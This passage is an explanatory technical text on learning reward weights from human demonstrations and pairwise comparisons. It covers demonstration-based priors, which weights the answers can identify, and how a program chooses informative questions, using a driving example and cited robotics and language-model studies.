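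Strictly, the probability of a demonstration also depends on what else the person could have done. The full formula divides by a sum over all possible trajectories. This sum changes with w and is very hard to compute. Palan and colleagues leave it out. As a result, a fast drive counts as evidence that the passenger likes speed even if the traffic made driving slower impossible.

Palan and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on three tasks, each with three or four features. They measured alignment as the cosine between the estimated and true weights. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the program reached an average alignment score that took many more comparisons to reach from the uniform prior.

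| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons from the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 questions. A demonstration from a real person may replace fewer, because these came from a planning program that knew the true weights.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft and, during the first 10 questions, for driving. For the robot arm, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the robot arm, so adding more of them concentrated the prior further from the true weights. They recommend using just one demonstration.

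They also compared the combined method with demonstrations alone by having 15 people teach a real robot arm. Each person gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions with the combined method, and gave five demonstrations with the other. Participants thought the robot did the task better with the combined method, and they preferred to use it. With demonstrations alone, the program often gave too much weight to avoiding an obstacle, and when the obstacle was moved closer, the robot sometimes did not try to reach its goal. Participants did not find the combined method easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

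Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether demonstrations come before or after a fixed set of comparisons. The order matters when the program chooses the questions, because it can choose better ones if it has already seen the demonstrations. In their work combining the two kinds of feedback, Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that demonstrations should come first. The argument is sound for a single question, but for a longer series it also assumes that choosing the best next question at each step produces the best series, which is not guaranteed. In their simulations with 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently better, but only slightly.

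### How a confident wrong prior wastes questions

Poor demonstrations are worse than none when they lead the program to give the wrong weights a high probability. Suppose the passenger's true weights are (0.6, 0.8), but they focused on speed and ignored distance when demonstrating. The program now gives a probability of 95% to the speed-only candidate and 5% to the true one. It then asks the passenger to choose between two equally fast drives, A and B, where A keeps 10 metres more clearance.

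The speed-only candidate gives A a probability of 0.50, and the true weights give it 0.69, so each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the true weights by only 1.38. Starting from odds of 19 to 1 against, it would take ten choices of A in a row to make the true weights more probable than the speed-only candidate. Since this passenger picks A only 69% of the time, the program would need about 40 questions on average. If the two candidates started with equal probabilities, one choice of A would be enough. A larger difference in clearance reduces the number of answers needed, but even a 30-metre difference requires about seven.

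A program that chooses its own questions may also skip the useful ones, because most such programs pick the question whose answer should reduce their uncertainty the most. At 95% confidence, the question about clearance is expected to give only about a fifth as much information as it would if the two candidates were equally likely. The program may therefore ask about something else, even though its largest error is in the weight on distance.

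### Correcting the prior feature by feature

*Asking Smarter Questions*, by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, keeps the reliable part of what the demonstrations taught and discards the rest. The method first sorts the features into three groups. A statistical test from the team's earlier work uses how the features vary across the demonstrations to find those the person taught poorly. A language model is asked ten times about each feature, and the majority answer determines whether the feature is irrelevant to the task.

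The program then draws Metropolis samples from the demonstration-based posterior, fits a Gaussian to them, and edits it group by group:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the mean and covariance, so the prior stays confident.
- For poorly taught features, it resets the mean to zero and makes the distribution flat, so any weight that fits inside the unit ball is equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it centres the weight on zero and makes the distribution narrow. The more of the ten votes were for "irrelevant", the narrower it is.

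Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so a program that chooses informative questions will ask about them without special instruction.

Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes in which a robot arm carries an object over a cluttered table. In one scene, the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. In the other, it carries a cup of coffee near a laptop and a person. Each scene has four relevant features, such as the distance to the person or the tilt of the cup, and four irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 combinations of scene and ignored features. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest.

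Averaged over all 20 combinations, the corrected prior scored 13.0% higher than the ordinary demonstration-based prior after 5 questions, and 11.3% higher after 10. The largest gain for any combination and number of questions was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The averages are a better guide to what to expect.

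A variant that used the fitted Gaussian without edits did worse than the original posterior, so the Gaussian shape itself was no advantage. Another variant, which corrected only the irrelevant features, helped, but less than the full method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about the features the teacher had ignored. The method depends on sorting the features correctly. When it misclassified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and did worse at first.

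The researchers also had the robot tell people which feature it was uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. The program then treated each answer as if it depended only on that feature. In simulation, this helped early on but could hurt later, because such answers contain no information about how to balance the features against one another.

Twelve people took part in an experiment with the coffee scene. Each answered 20 questions under each of four conditions, which paired the ordinary or corrected prior with or without the explanation. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher that ignored the distance to the laptop in one task and to the person in the other. The table shows each condition's gain in reward after ten questions, compared with the ordinary prior and no explanation. Each gain is divided by how much it varied between participants.

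| Condition | Gain in reward | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 = favourite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected prior | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Both additions improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and using them together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The explanation also reduced the workload and made the questions easier to understand and answer. The corrected prior had no detectable effect on these measures, unsurprisingly, because participants never saw it. The differences in rank were too small to rule out chance. One participant liked being told which feature to look at, while another was unsure how much to prioritise it over the rest.

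The experiment tested the prior under favourable conditions. The researchers gave the program the correct grouping of the features, and they told participants what a good trajectory was, so the answers did not reflect people's own tastes.

Merker and colleagues also took rewards learned in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the knife still passed much closer to the cat after ten questions with the ordinary prior than it did with the corrected prior. The same happened with the stove. When the neglected feature was whether the knife pointed at the cat, the two priors led to similar paths. The available trajectories varied widely in where the knife pointed, so even a program that chose its questions at random could easily find comparisons that revealed this preference.

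## Which reward weights the answers can tell apart

A good prior reduces the number of questions a program needs. However, some properties of the reward weights cannot be learned no matter how many questions the passenger answers, and for those the program can only rely on its prior. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. For comparisons, unlimited data means that the passenger answers every question on a list enough times, independently each time, to show exactly how often they choose A in each. If two weight vectors predict the same frequencies for the whole list, no number of answers to those questions can tell them apart.

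### The spanning condition

Suppose the program knows β, and β is greater than zero. Under the logistic choice model, two weight vectors w and w′ predict the same frequency for a question only if β w·ψ = β w′·ψ, because the logistic curve always rises and so never takes the same value twice. Dividing by β and rearranging gives

(w − w′)·ψ = 0.

The two vectors therefore agree on a question only if their difference is at right angles to ψ.

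Unlimited logistic answers determine w if and only if the feature differences ψ on the list span all d dimensions, meaning that every vector with d entries is a weighted sum of them. If they span all d dimensions, then w − w′ is such a sum. If w − w′ is also at right angles to every ψ, it is at right angles to itself, so it is zero and w = w′. If the feature differences do not span all d dimensions, some nonzero vector v is at right angles to all of them, and w and w + v predict the same answers to every question.

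The two questions from the three-candidate example, with ψ = (2, −1) and ψ = (−1, 1), span both dimensions. A passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1 would choose A 59.9% of the time in the first question and 55.0% in the second. The log-odds are 0.4 and 0.2, so 2w₁ − w₂ = 0.4 and −w₁ + w₂ = 0.2. Adding the equations gives w₁ = 0.6, and then w₂ = 0.8.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use the same condition to personalise language models. They train many versions of a model, each to score well on one measure, such as the coherence of a story. They then infer how much each measure matters to a user from that person's choices, and merge the versions in those proportions. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true weights if the choice model is right, the questions are independent random draws whose feature differences span the space, and the prior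 gives some probability to the neighbourhood of every permitted weight vector.

Shen and colleagues use 29 measures for summaries of radiology reports. The weights must add up to 1, which leaves 28 free directions. Each comparison can inform at most one new direction, so after 10 comparisons there is no direct evidence about at least 18 directions. In simulations across three tasks, the program's 90% intervals for βw contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons. This does not show that 10 comparisons are enough, because the simulated users came from the program's own model and prior. In that case, a correctly computed posterior has accurate intervals after any number of answers, including none.

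### Constants and features that never vary

Adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory does not change any answer, because answers depend only on differences in reward. Comparisons between drives therefore cannot show whether the passenger likes both drives or hates both. This does not matter if the car only has to choose among drives. To learn whether the passenger would rather stay at home, the designer has to include staying at home as one of the options.

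In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note the same ambiguity in reward models for language models. Both responses in a comparison usually answer the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. In a linear reward model, any feature that depends only on the prompt, such as prompt length, also cancels. If a response to one prompt scores higher than a response to another, that is therefore weak evidence that people would like the first response more.

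If each item has its own score and no features, the scores can be identified up to a constant only if the comparisons link all the items. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition that the comparison graph is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. With a linear reward, the program can also learn about drives the passenger has never seen. Three suitable questions, repeated often enough, determine three weights and therefore the reward of every possible drive, up to a constant.

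A more serious problem arises when the two drives in every pair have the same clearance, because the weight on clearance then drops out of the formula. For any given weight on speed, the posterior for the weight on clearance is the same as the prior. Shen and colleagues prove this for any direction at right angles to all the questions.

The result holds only for given values of the other weights. The overall distribution of the weight on clearance can still change if the prior links the weights. Suppose the prior is uniform on the ball of radius 1, and the answers show that the weight on speed is 0.9. The weight on clearance must then lie between −0.44 and 0.44, and its standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.25, although no question was about clearance. Its average is still zero, so it remains unclear whether the passenger wants more clearance or less. A Gaussian prior with independent weights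 avoids this false narrowing.

### Features that move together

A feature can vary from question to question and still have an unidentifiable weight. Suppose a designer adds cabin noise as a third feature, and noise always rises by one unit for every extra 10 metres per second. The first and third entries of ψ are then always equal, so

w·ψ = (w₁ + w₃)ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂.

The answers determine the sum w₁ + w₃ but not how it divides between speed and noise. A passenger with weights (2, 1, −1), who likes speed and dislikes noise, gives the same answers as one with weights (1, 1, 0), who doesn't mind noise.

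With independent Gaussian priors of equal width centred on zero, the program splits the sum evenly, and its average estimate approaches (0.5, 1, 0.5). This implies that the passenger enjoys noise, but neither person does. The mistake has no effect as long as the relationship between speed and noise stays the same. In a car that is equally quiet at all speeds, though, an extra 10 metres per second is worth 2 points to the first passenger and 1 to the second, while the program estimates 0.5.

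If noise occasionally departs from speed, even slightly, the feature differences span the space and unlimited answers can separate the two weights. But the number needed can be very large. The information an answer gives about a direction is proportional to the square of the feature difference ψ along that direction, so features that separate by a tenth as much require roughly a hundred times as many answers.

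Designers can create this problem without noticing. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses eight features to describe how a robot arm serves a drink. Three of them record whether the drink is orange juice, water or milk, and each is either 0 or 1. If the robot always serves exactly one drink, these three features add up to 1, so the differences between any two options on these features add up to 0. Adding the same number to all three weights then changes no answer, and the questions can span at most seven of the eight dimensions. Statisticians commonly fix this by dropping one of the three features and measuring the other two drinks against the dropped one.

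### Features that are missing

If φ omits a feature that matters to the passenger, the program can settle on a single weight vector that is wrong, even when the questions span all d dimensions.

Suppose the passenger's weights are 1 for speed, 1 for clearance and 2 for smoothness, but the program measures only speed and clearance. In the drives it shows, every extra 10 metres per second lowers smoothness by one unit. The true reward difference is then ψ₁ + ψ₂ − 2ψ₁ = −ψ₁ + ψ₂. With enough answers, the program learns the weights (−1, 1), which wrongly imply that the passenger dislikes speed. These weights perfectly predict every answer about such drives, so the data contain no sign of the mistake. If the two drives in every pair were equally smooth, the program would learn the correct weights, (1, 1).

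Smoothness may also vary independently of the other features. Suppose A is one unit smoother than B in half the questions and one unit rougher in the rest. When A is also 10 metres per second faster, with the same clearance, the passenger chooses it 95% of the time if it is smoother and 27% of the time if it is rougher. The average is 61%, and the program, which doesn't measure smoothness, infers a weight on speed of 0.45 instead of 1. The inferred weight on clearance shrinks in the same way. The ratio between the two weights is still correct, but the passenger looks less consistent than they are.

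Pukdee and colleagues show the general rule behind these outcomes. Fitting the logistic model finds the reward, among those it can represent, whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, counting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Shen and colleagues point out that the choice of questions therefore affects which reward the program learns, as well as how quickly. A wrong formula for how people choose has a similar effect.

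Katz and colleagues used a driving simulator to look for features missing from a hand-made set. Each of 15 licensed drivers answered 100 questions chosen by the program and 75 test questions. For each driver, the researchers fitted one model with four hand-made features and another that added a feature a neural network learned from the driver's answers. The added feature improved accuracy on the test questions by 2% to 21% for 14 of the drivers. The hand-made features already predicted the remaining driver's answers better than anyone else's. The network's inputs were position on the road, heading, speed and distance to the other car, so the learned feature could not capture anything unrelated to them, such as cabin noise. The gains probably came from nonlinear effects and interactions that the hand-made features left out.

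### The length of w and the consistency of the answers

So far we have assumed that β is known. If it is not, there is a further ambiguity, because the logistic formula contains β and w only as the product βw. Weights of (3, 4) with β = 1 and weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 5 both give βw = (3, 4), so they assign every answer the same probability. The first passenger cares more strongly and the second answers more reliably, but their answers cannot reveal this. For the same reason, we cannot tell from comparisons alone which of two passengers cares more about a quiet ride.

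Programs resolve this by convention. They can set β to 1 and let w have any length, or set the length of w to 1 and estimate β. Shen and colleagues use nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and estimate the consistency separately.

Fixing both is a substantive assumption about how consistent people are. The 2018 conference paper from Stanford ILIAD limits w to a ball of radius 1 and uses the logistic formula with β = 1. A longer w then means more consistent answers, but for a ψ of length 1, no choice probability can exceed 0.73. A passenger who picks the better drive 95% of the time in such questions does not fit the model unless the designer rescales the features.

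The length of w does not affect perfectly reliable answers, as with the hard cuts described earlier, so even an unlimited variety of questions can reveal only the direction of w.

Noisy answers do reveal the length of the weight vector if the form of the noise is known. Take ψ = (1, −1) and β = 1. The passenger mistakenly picks A 27% of the time with weights (3, 4) and 45% of the time with weights (0.6, 0.8). Without noise, the passenger would always pick B with either set of weights. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) concludes that unlimited logistic answers leave less ambiguity than perfectly reliable ones, but cautions that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. The paper's rewards apply to individual steps instead of whole trajectories, which adds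 further ambiguities.

A related effect occurs in one-bit compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from measurements that record only a sign. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (2014) shows that the signal's length cannot be recovered from the signs of plain weighted sums, but that adding a known, nonzero number, called dither, to each sum before recording its sign makes recovery possible. *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) likewise finds that random dither "can actually help with signal reconstruction".

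For the passenger, a discount on one of the two drives could serve as the known number. If a passenger with reliable answers accepts a slower drive for a discount of 5 euros but not for 4, the extra speed is worth between 4 and 5 euros to them. The discount is an extra feature whose weight the designer fixes in advance, so the program learns the other weights in euros.

### A limited set of options leaves a cone

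Even the direction of w may stay uncertain when the answers are reliable. Each answer cuts the space of weights with a plane through the origin, so the remaining region is a cone, or a wedge if there are two features. A finite set of trajectories gives only finitely many planes, so the cone stops shrinking once the passenger has ranked all the trajectories.

Suppose the car can drive in only three ways. Speed and clearance are measured relative to a baseline drive, which has φ = (0, 0). The fast drive has φ = (1, 0) and the roomy drive has φ = (0, 1). Comparing the drives in pairs reveals whether w₁ is positive, whether w₂ is positive, and which of the two is larger. The lines w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ = w₂ divide the possible weights into six wedges, one for each ranking of the drives. The table measures angles from the direction in which only speed counts, turning towards clearance.

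| Ranking, best first | Directions of w | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, roomy, baseline | 0° to 45° | 45° |
| Roomy, fast, baseline | 45° to 90° | 45° |
| Roomy, baseline, fast | 90° to 180° | 90° |
| Baseline, roomy, fast | 180° to 225° | 45° |
| Baseline, fast, roomy | 225° to 270° | 45° |
| Fast, baseline, roomy | 270° to 360° | 90° |

A passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8), at an angle of 53°, ranks roomy first and baseline last. So does one with weights (0.1, 1), at 84°, who cares ten times as much about clearance as about speed. If both passengers always choose the drive they rank higher, no question about these three drives can distinguish them. Logistic answers to the same questions, with a known β, would eventually determine w exactly, because the questions span both dimensions.

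A new drive can narrow the wedge. If the car could also offer a drive with φ = (2, 0), the passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) would prefer it to the roomy drive, and that answer would limit the angle to between 45° and 63°. With two features, N drives produce at most N(N − 1) wedges, so ten drives could produce 90, with an average width of 4°.

A different kind of answer can narrow it too. Wilde and colleagues replace the choice between A and B with a slider that shows how strongly the person prefers one. Suppose the passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) moves the slider all the way only for the largest reward difference among the three drives, which is 0.8. They move it 75% of the way towards fast when comparing fast with baseline, and 25% of the way towards roomy when comparing roomy with fast. The weight on speed is therefore 0.75 of the full range, and the weight on clearance is 0.25 more.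 Their ratio is 3 to 4, which fixes the direction of w exactly. The slider positions don't determine the length of w, because doubling all the rewards also doubles the range and leaves the positions unchanged.

In simulated driving with ten features and moderately noisy answers, the average alignment score after 20 questions was 0.90 with the slider and 0.79 with ordinary choices that included an "about equal" option.

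### Exact weights, direction, ranking and best behaviour

Whether a remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the designer will use the reward function. According to Skalse and colleagues, the data are sufficient for a use if every reward function that fits them gives the same result in that use. For a passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) and the three original drives, the requirements are as follows.

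| Goal | Weights that achieve it |
|---|---|
| Predict how often the passenger chooses each drive, with β known | Only (0.6, 0.8) |
| Rank any two drives, including new ones | All positive multiples of (0.6, 0.8) |
| Rank the three drives | All directions between 45° and 90° |
| Find the best of the three | All directions between 45° and 180° |

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* argues that a designer often doesn't need exact weights. For example, a weight that affects only a few trajectories has little influence on how most trajectories rank.

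A correct ranking of the drives is not always enough to choose the best option, though. Suppose the car can take the fast drive for certain or try a road that gives the roomy drive or the baseline drive with equal probability. The passenger with weights (0.6, 0.8) expects a reward of 0.6 from the fast drive and 0.4 from the uncertain road, so the fast drive is better. Someone with weights (0.3, 0.95) ranks the three drives in the same order but expects 0.3 from the fast drive and about 0.48 from the uncertain road, so the uncertain road is better. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random, because they show the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps.

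Researchers who simulate users know the true weights and usually measure success by the alignment score, which is close to 1 when the angle between the estimated and true weights is small. Estimated weights with a score close to 1 can still imply the wrong answer to some questions. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have an alignment score of 0.96, but for ψ = (1, −1) their reward differences are −0.2 and 0.2, so each gives a higher reward to a different drive. The angle between them is 16°, so they would imply different answers to 9% of questions if ψ were equally likely to point in any direction.

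Among the three drives, the estimate (0.8, 0.6) selects the fast drive, which earns a reward of 0.6 under the true weights (0.6, 0.8), while the roomy drive would earn 0.8. The estimate (0, 1) has an alignment score of only 0.80, but it selects the roomy drive, so no reward is lost.

The alignment score can also be too low. In the drinks task, suppose the true weights on juice, water and milk are (1, 0, 0) and the estimate is (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). They differ only by a constant, so they predict the same answers and lead to the same behaviour, but the score for these three weights is 0.82.

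*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives an example from path planning. A simulated user values short paths and smooth turns equally, and two estimates of the user's weights each have an alignment score of 0.98. For one goal, the path planned with the first estimate earns 0.08 points less reward than the best path, and the path planned with the second earns 0.52 less. For another goal, the first estimate's path earns 0.17 less, and the second's earns as much as the best path.

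They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for any alignment score below 1, because two different directions always disagree about some ψ, and making that ψ longer increases the loss without changing the alignment score. In practice, features are bounded. If w and its estimate both have length 1 and no two trajectories' features are more than L apart, the loss is at most L times the distance between the two weight vectors. For an alignment score of 0.96, that bound is 0.28L.

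Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how common the problem is by treating randomly drawn weights as estimates of one another in three robot tasks. The average correlation between the alignment score and the reward earned was only 0.41 to 0.45. Most random weights are poor estimates, so the correlation might differ for weights learned from many answers.

Measuring the reward earned addresses the designer's goal directly, but only for the situations tested. The correlation between the reward earned in one new scenario and in another averaged 0.44 for path planning and 0.48 for driving. It was 0.80 in the drinks task.

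With real people, the true weights are unknown, so researchers need other measures. One is how well the posterior predicts answers not used to compute it. Another is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. It measures how closely a person's ranking of behaviours matches the ranking under a given reward function. Access to this coefficient helped 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners in a study select better reward functions.

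Measures can also give conflicting results with real people. Wilde and colleagues had 18 people teach the drink-serving robot. After ten questions, slider answers led to better predictions of new answers than ordinary choices did, but people's ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly. Wilde and colleagues suspect that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a drink and a path that people liked, but that predicting their choices between two mediocre options required more precise weights.

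## Choosing the next comparison

The number of questions a person has to answer depends partly on which ones the program asks. If every plausible passenger would pick the same drive, the program learns almost nothing from the answer. Ideally, the program would plan a whole series in advance, with a follow-up for every possible answer. But ten questions already allow 1,024 sequences of answers, and finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so there is no known efficient method. Most programs are therefore greedy. They score the possible questions using the current posterior, ask the highest-scoring one, update the posterior and repeat.

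### Volume removal

The 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues scores questions by volume removal. After an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each w by the probability of that answer under w. Before the program divides by the total, the products add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the removed volume. If the passenger chooses A, this volume is the average of 1 − P(A | w) over the current posterior. The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it takes the smaller of the two possible volumes and looks for the question that makes it as large as possible:

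maximise over ψ: min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] ).

The average of 1 − P(A | w) is the predicted probability of B. The score is therefore the predicted probability of the less likely answer, and it can't exceed 0.5. For question 1 in the three-candidate example, the predicted probability of A is 0.583, so the score is 0.417.

This rule is sensible when answers are perfectly reliable. The removed volume is then the share of the weights that the answer rules out, and a comparison that splits the weights evenly always rules out half of them.

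To compute a pair of drives from scratch, Sadigh and colleagues replace the averages with averages over sampled weights, which makes the score a smooth function of the cars' starting positions and controls. A numerical optimiser then adjusts the positions and controls to raise the score. In the driving experiments described earlier, where an artificial user always picked the drive with the higher true reward, this method beat both unoptimised questions and a ready-made set. The unoptimised questions were only partly random. The competing program chose a traffic scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current posterior, and showed the best drive for each vector.

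The researchers also let the programs pick any feature difference ψ directly, without finding two drives that produce it. Choosing questions actively still helped, but computing them from scratch was no longer better than picking them from a ready-made set. Such a set can cover a five-dimensional space of feature differences fairly well, but not the much larger space of possible drives.

### Why an identical pair gets the top score

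In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a program can maximise volume removal by showing the same trajectory twice. Let p be the predicted probability of A. The passenger chooses A with probability p, which removes a volume of 1 − p, and chooses B with probability 1 − p, which removes p. The expected removed volume is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 1 − p² − (1 − p)².

This score is never more than ½, and it equals ½ only if p = ½. For an identical pair, ψ is zero and the logistic formula gives ½ for every w, so the score reaches its maximum. The published proof averages the squared probabilities over w, whereas this score squares the average probabilities. The two expressions differ for most questions, but both have a maximum of ½ and reach it for an identical pair.

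The problem is that the program measures the volume before dividing by the total. An answer about an identical pair halves the probability of every w, which halves the volume, but dividing by the total then restores the distribution the program had before the question.

Volume removal still worked in the driving simulator because its score has many local peaks. The optimiser usually stops at one of these before it finds a pair of identical options, and the resulting question may be informative. But many of the questions are hard to answer. Suppose a robot's ideal speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. With volume removal, the person would have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which few people could tell apart.

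### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a choice between two options, where one has probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the answer is 1 bit if both options are equally likely, 0.08 bits if one has a probability of 99%, and zero if the answer is certain.

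Computing the information gain directly would require a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut, because

p(w | answer) / p(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer).

If the program takes the logarithm of the left side and averages it over all weights and answers, the result is the expected drop in the entropy of w. The same average of the right side must be equal to it, and it works out as

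information gain = h(P(A)) − E[h(P(A | w))].

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would be even if w were known, averaged over the posterior. The program can estimate both from the weight samples it already has, with about as much computation as volume removal needs.

Suppose only two weight vectors are possible and they are equally likely. The table shows the uncertainties and the information gain in bits for three questions.

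| Probability of A under the two weight vectors | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |

Volume removal scores the first two questions equally because the program can't predict the answer to either. But the passenger is guessing on the first question, while on the second she almost always knows which drive is better, and her answer nearly settles which weight vector is right. The last question is as easy for the passenger as the second, but the program can already predict the answer.

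The two rules also disagree about the motorway passenger with three equally likely candidates.

| ψ | How A differs from B | Volume score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, −0.02) | 0.2 m/s faster, 20 cm closer to another car | 0.4997 | 0.00005 |
| (2, −2) | 20 m/s faster, 20 m closer | 0.467 | 0.32 |
| (2, −1) | 20 m/s faster, 10 m closer | 0.417 | 0.20 |

Volume removal would choose the first question, even though nobody could tell its two drives apart, while information gain ranks that question last. Information gain needs no extra term to favor easy questions. But ease is estimated from the choice model, so the method can still pick hard questions if that model describes the person badly.

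### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching around obstacles with a Fetch robot arm. They drew 100 random weight vectors as the true preferences of simulated users, and each program chose from 500,000 pairs generated in advance. The program using information gain learned the weights faster on every task, as measured by the alignment score. It also did better when the programs computed trajectories from scratch, which the researchers tested on three tasks.

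The simulated users made fewer mistakes when questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal, especially in the early questions. They made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions. Random pairs are often easy to answer, but many are uninformative.

In the study with real people, 15 participants answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. They first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. For each task, participants then answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method produced each one.

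Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not tell apart, and the difference between the methods was significant for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared the behaviour learned by each method and rated the information-gain behaviour as closer to their preferences on both (p < 0.05). The researchers left the robot arm out of this comparison because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long.

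These results favour information gain over volume removal. However, the study with real people did not include random questions, so it does not show how much a person gains when a program chooses questions carefully rather than at random.

### "About equal" answers

A person who can't decide between two drives could also say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" option with a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person reliably notices. With β fixed at 1, the probabilities are

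P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ)),

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ)),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B).

These probabilities add up to 1, and at δ = 0 they reduce to the ordinary logistic model. For δ = 1, a passenger comparing two equally good drives says "about equal" 46% of the time. If A is better by 3 points, the share of "about equal" answers falls to 10%.

The "about equal" option improved learning with both rules in the simulations, partly because it reduced the number of wrong answers. It also helped because an "about equal" answer is itself evidence, making weights with w·ψ near zero more probable. When the researchers discarded these answers, learning slowed on three of the four tasks and barely changed on the linear system.

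People probably differ in how small a difference they notice. Bıyık and colleagues therefore simulated users with values of δ between 0 and 2 and had the program learn δ together with w. Learning δ worked less well than knowing it in advance, but better than forcing users to choose between A and B.

The new option also changes how volume removal scores an identical pair. With three possible answers, the highest possible score is ⅔, reached only when all three are equally likely. For δ = 1, an identical pair scores 0.64, so it is no longer the best question. But if δ is log 2, or about 0.69, each answer to an identical pair has a probability of exactly ⅓, and the pair gets the top score again.

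### What the greedy guarantees cover

Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound for greedy volume removal. To remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, the greedy method needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 90% as much volume, the factor is about 2.3, so if the best strategy used 20 questions, the greedy method would need at most 47. But nobody knows how many questions the best strategy needs, so the bound does not give an absolute number. It also does not account for errors from sampling the weights or from the optimiser.

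A more basic problem is that a program can remove volume without learning anything. A program that asks someone to compare two identical options ten times removes 99.9% of the volume, the most any strategy can expect to remove with ten questions. It satisfies the theorem, yet its posterior is the same as its prior. In their 2020 journal article, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is of little use for judging learning, because it concerns the unnormalised distribution.

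Information gain does measure learning, so a similar guarantee for it would be more useful. The 2019 paper offers one, based on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. For example, a new sensor usually adds less coverage in a building that already has many sensors than in one with few. If a quantity is submodular and never falls when items are added, choosing k items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with k items.

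In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005), Krause and Guestrin show that information gain is submodular if the observations are independent given the unknown quantity, but not in general. Comparisons meet this condition when each answer depends only on the question and w. The classical 63% guarantee therefore holds for a program that chooses its whole list of comparisons before hearing any answers.

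A program that reacts to answers needs a stronger condition called adaptive submodularity (Golovin and Krause, 2010, *Adaptive Submodularity*). An item's expected benefit must never rise after further observations, whatever they are. If this condition holds and the expected benefit is never negative, a greedy program that reacts to answers achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive strategy. Volume removal meets the condition, but information gain does not.

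Suppose the prior is overconfident, as in the earlier example, with a probability of 95% on the speed-only candidate and 5% on the mixed one. The question about 10 metres of extra clearance is then worth only 0.005 bits. Before asking it, the program offers a choice between A and B, where A is 30 metres per second faster but passes 30 metres closer to another car.

| Answer to the first question | Probability of this answer | Probability of the mixed candidate afterwards | Value of the clearance question (bits) |
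|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 2% | 0.002 |
| B | 8% | 42% | 0.026 |

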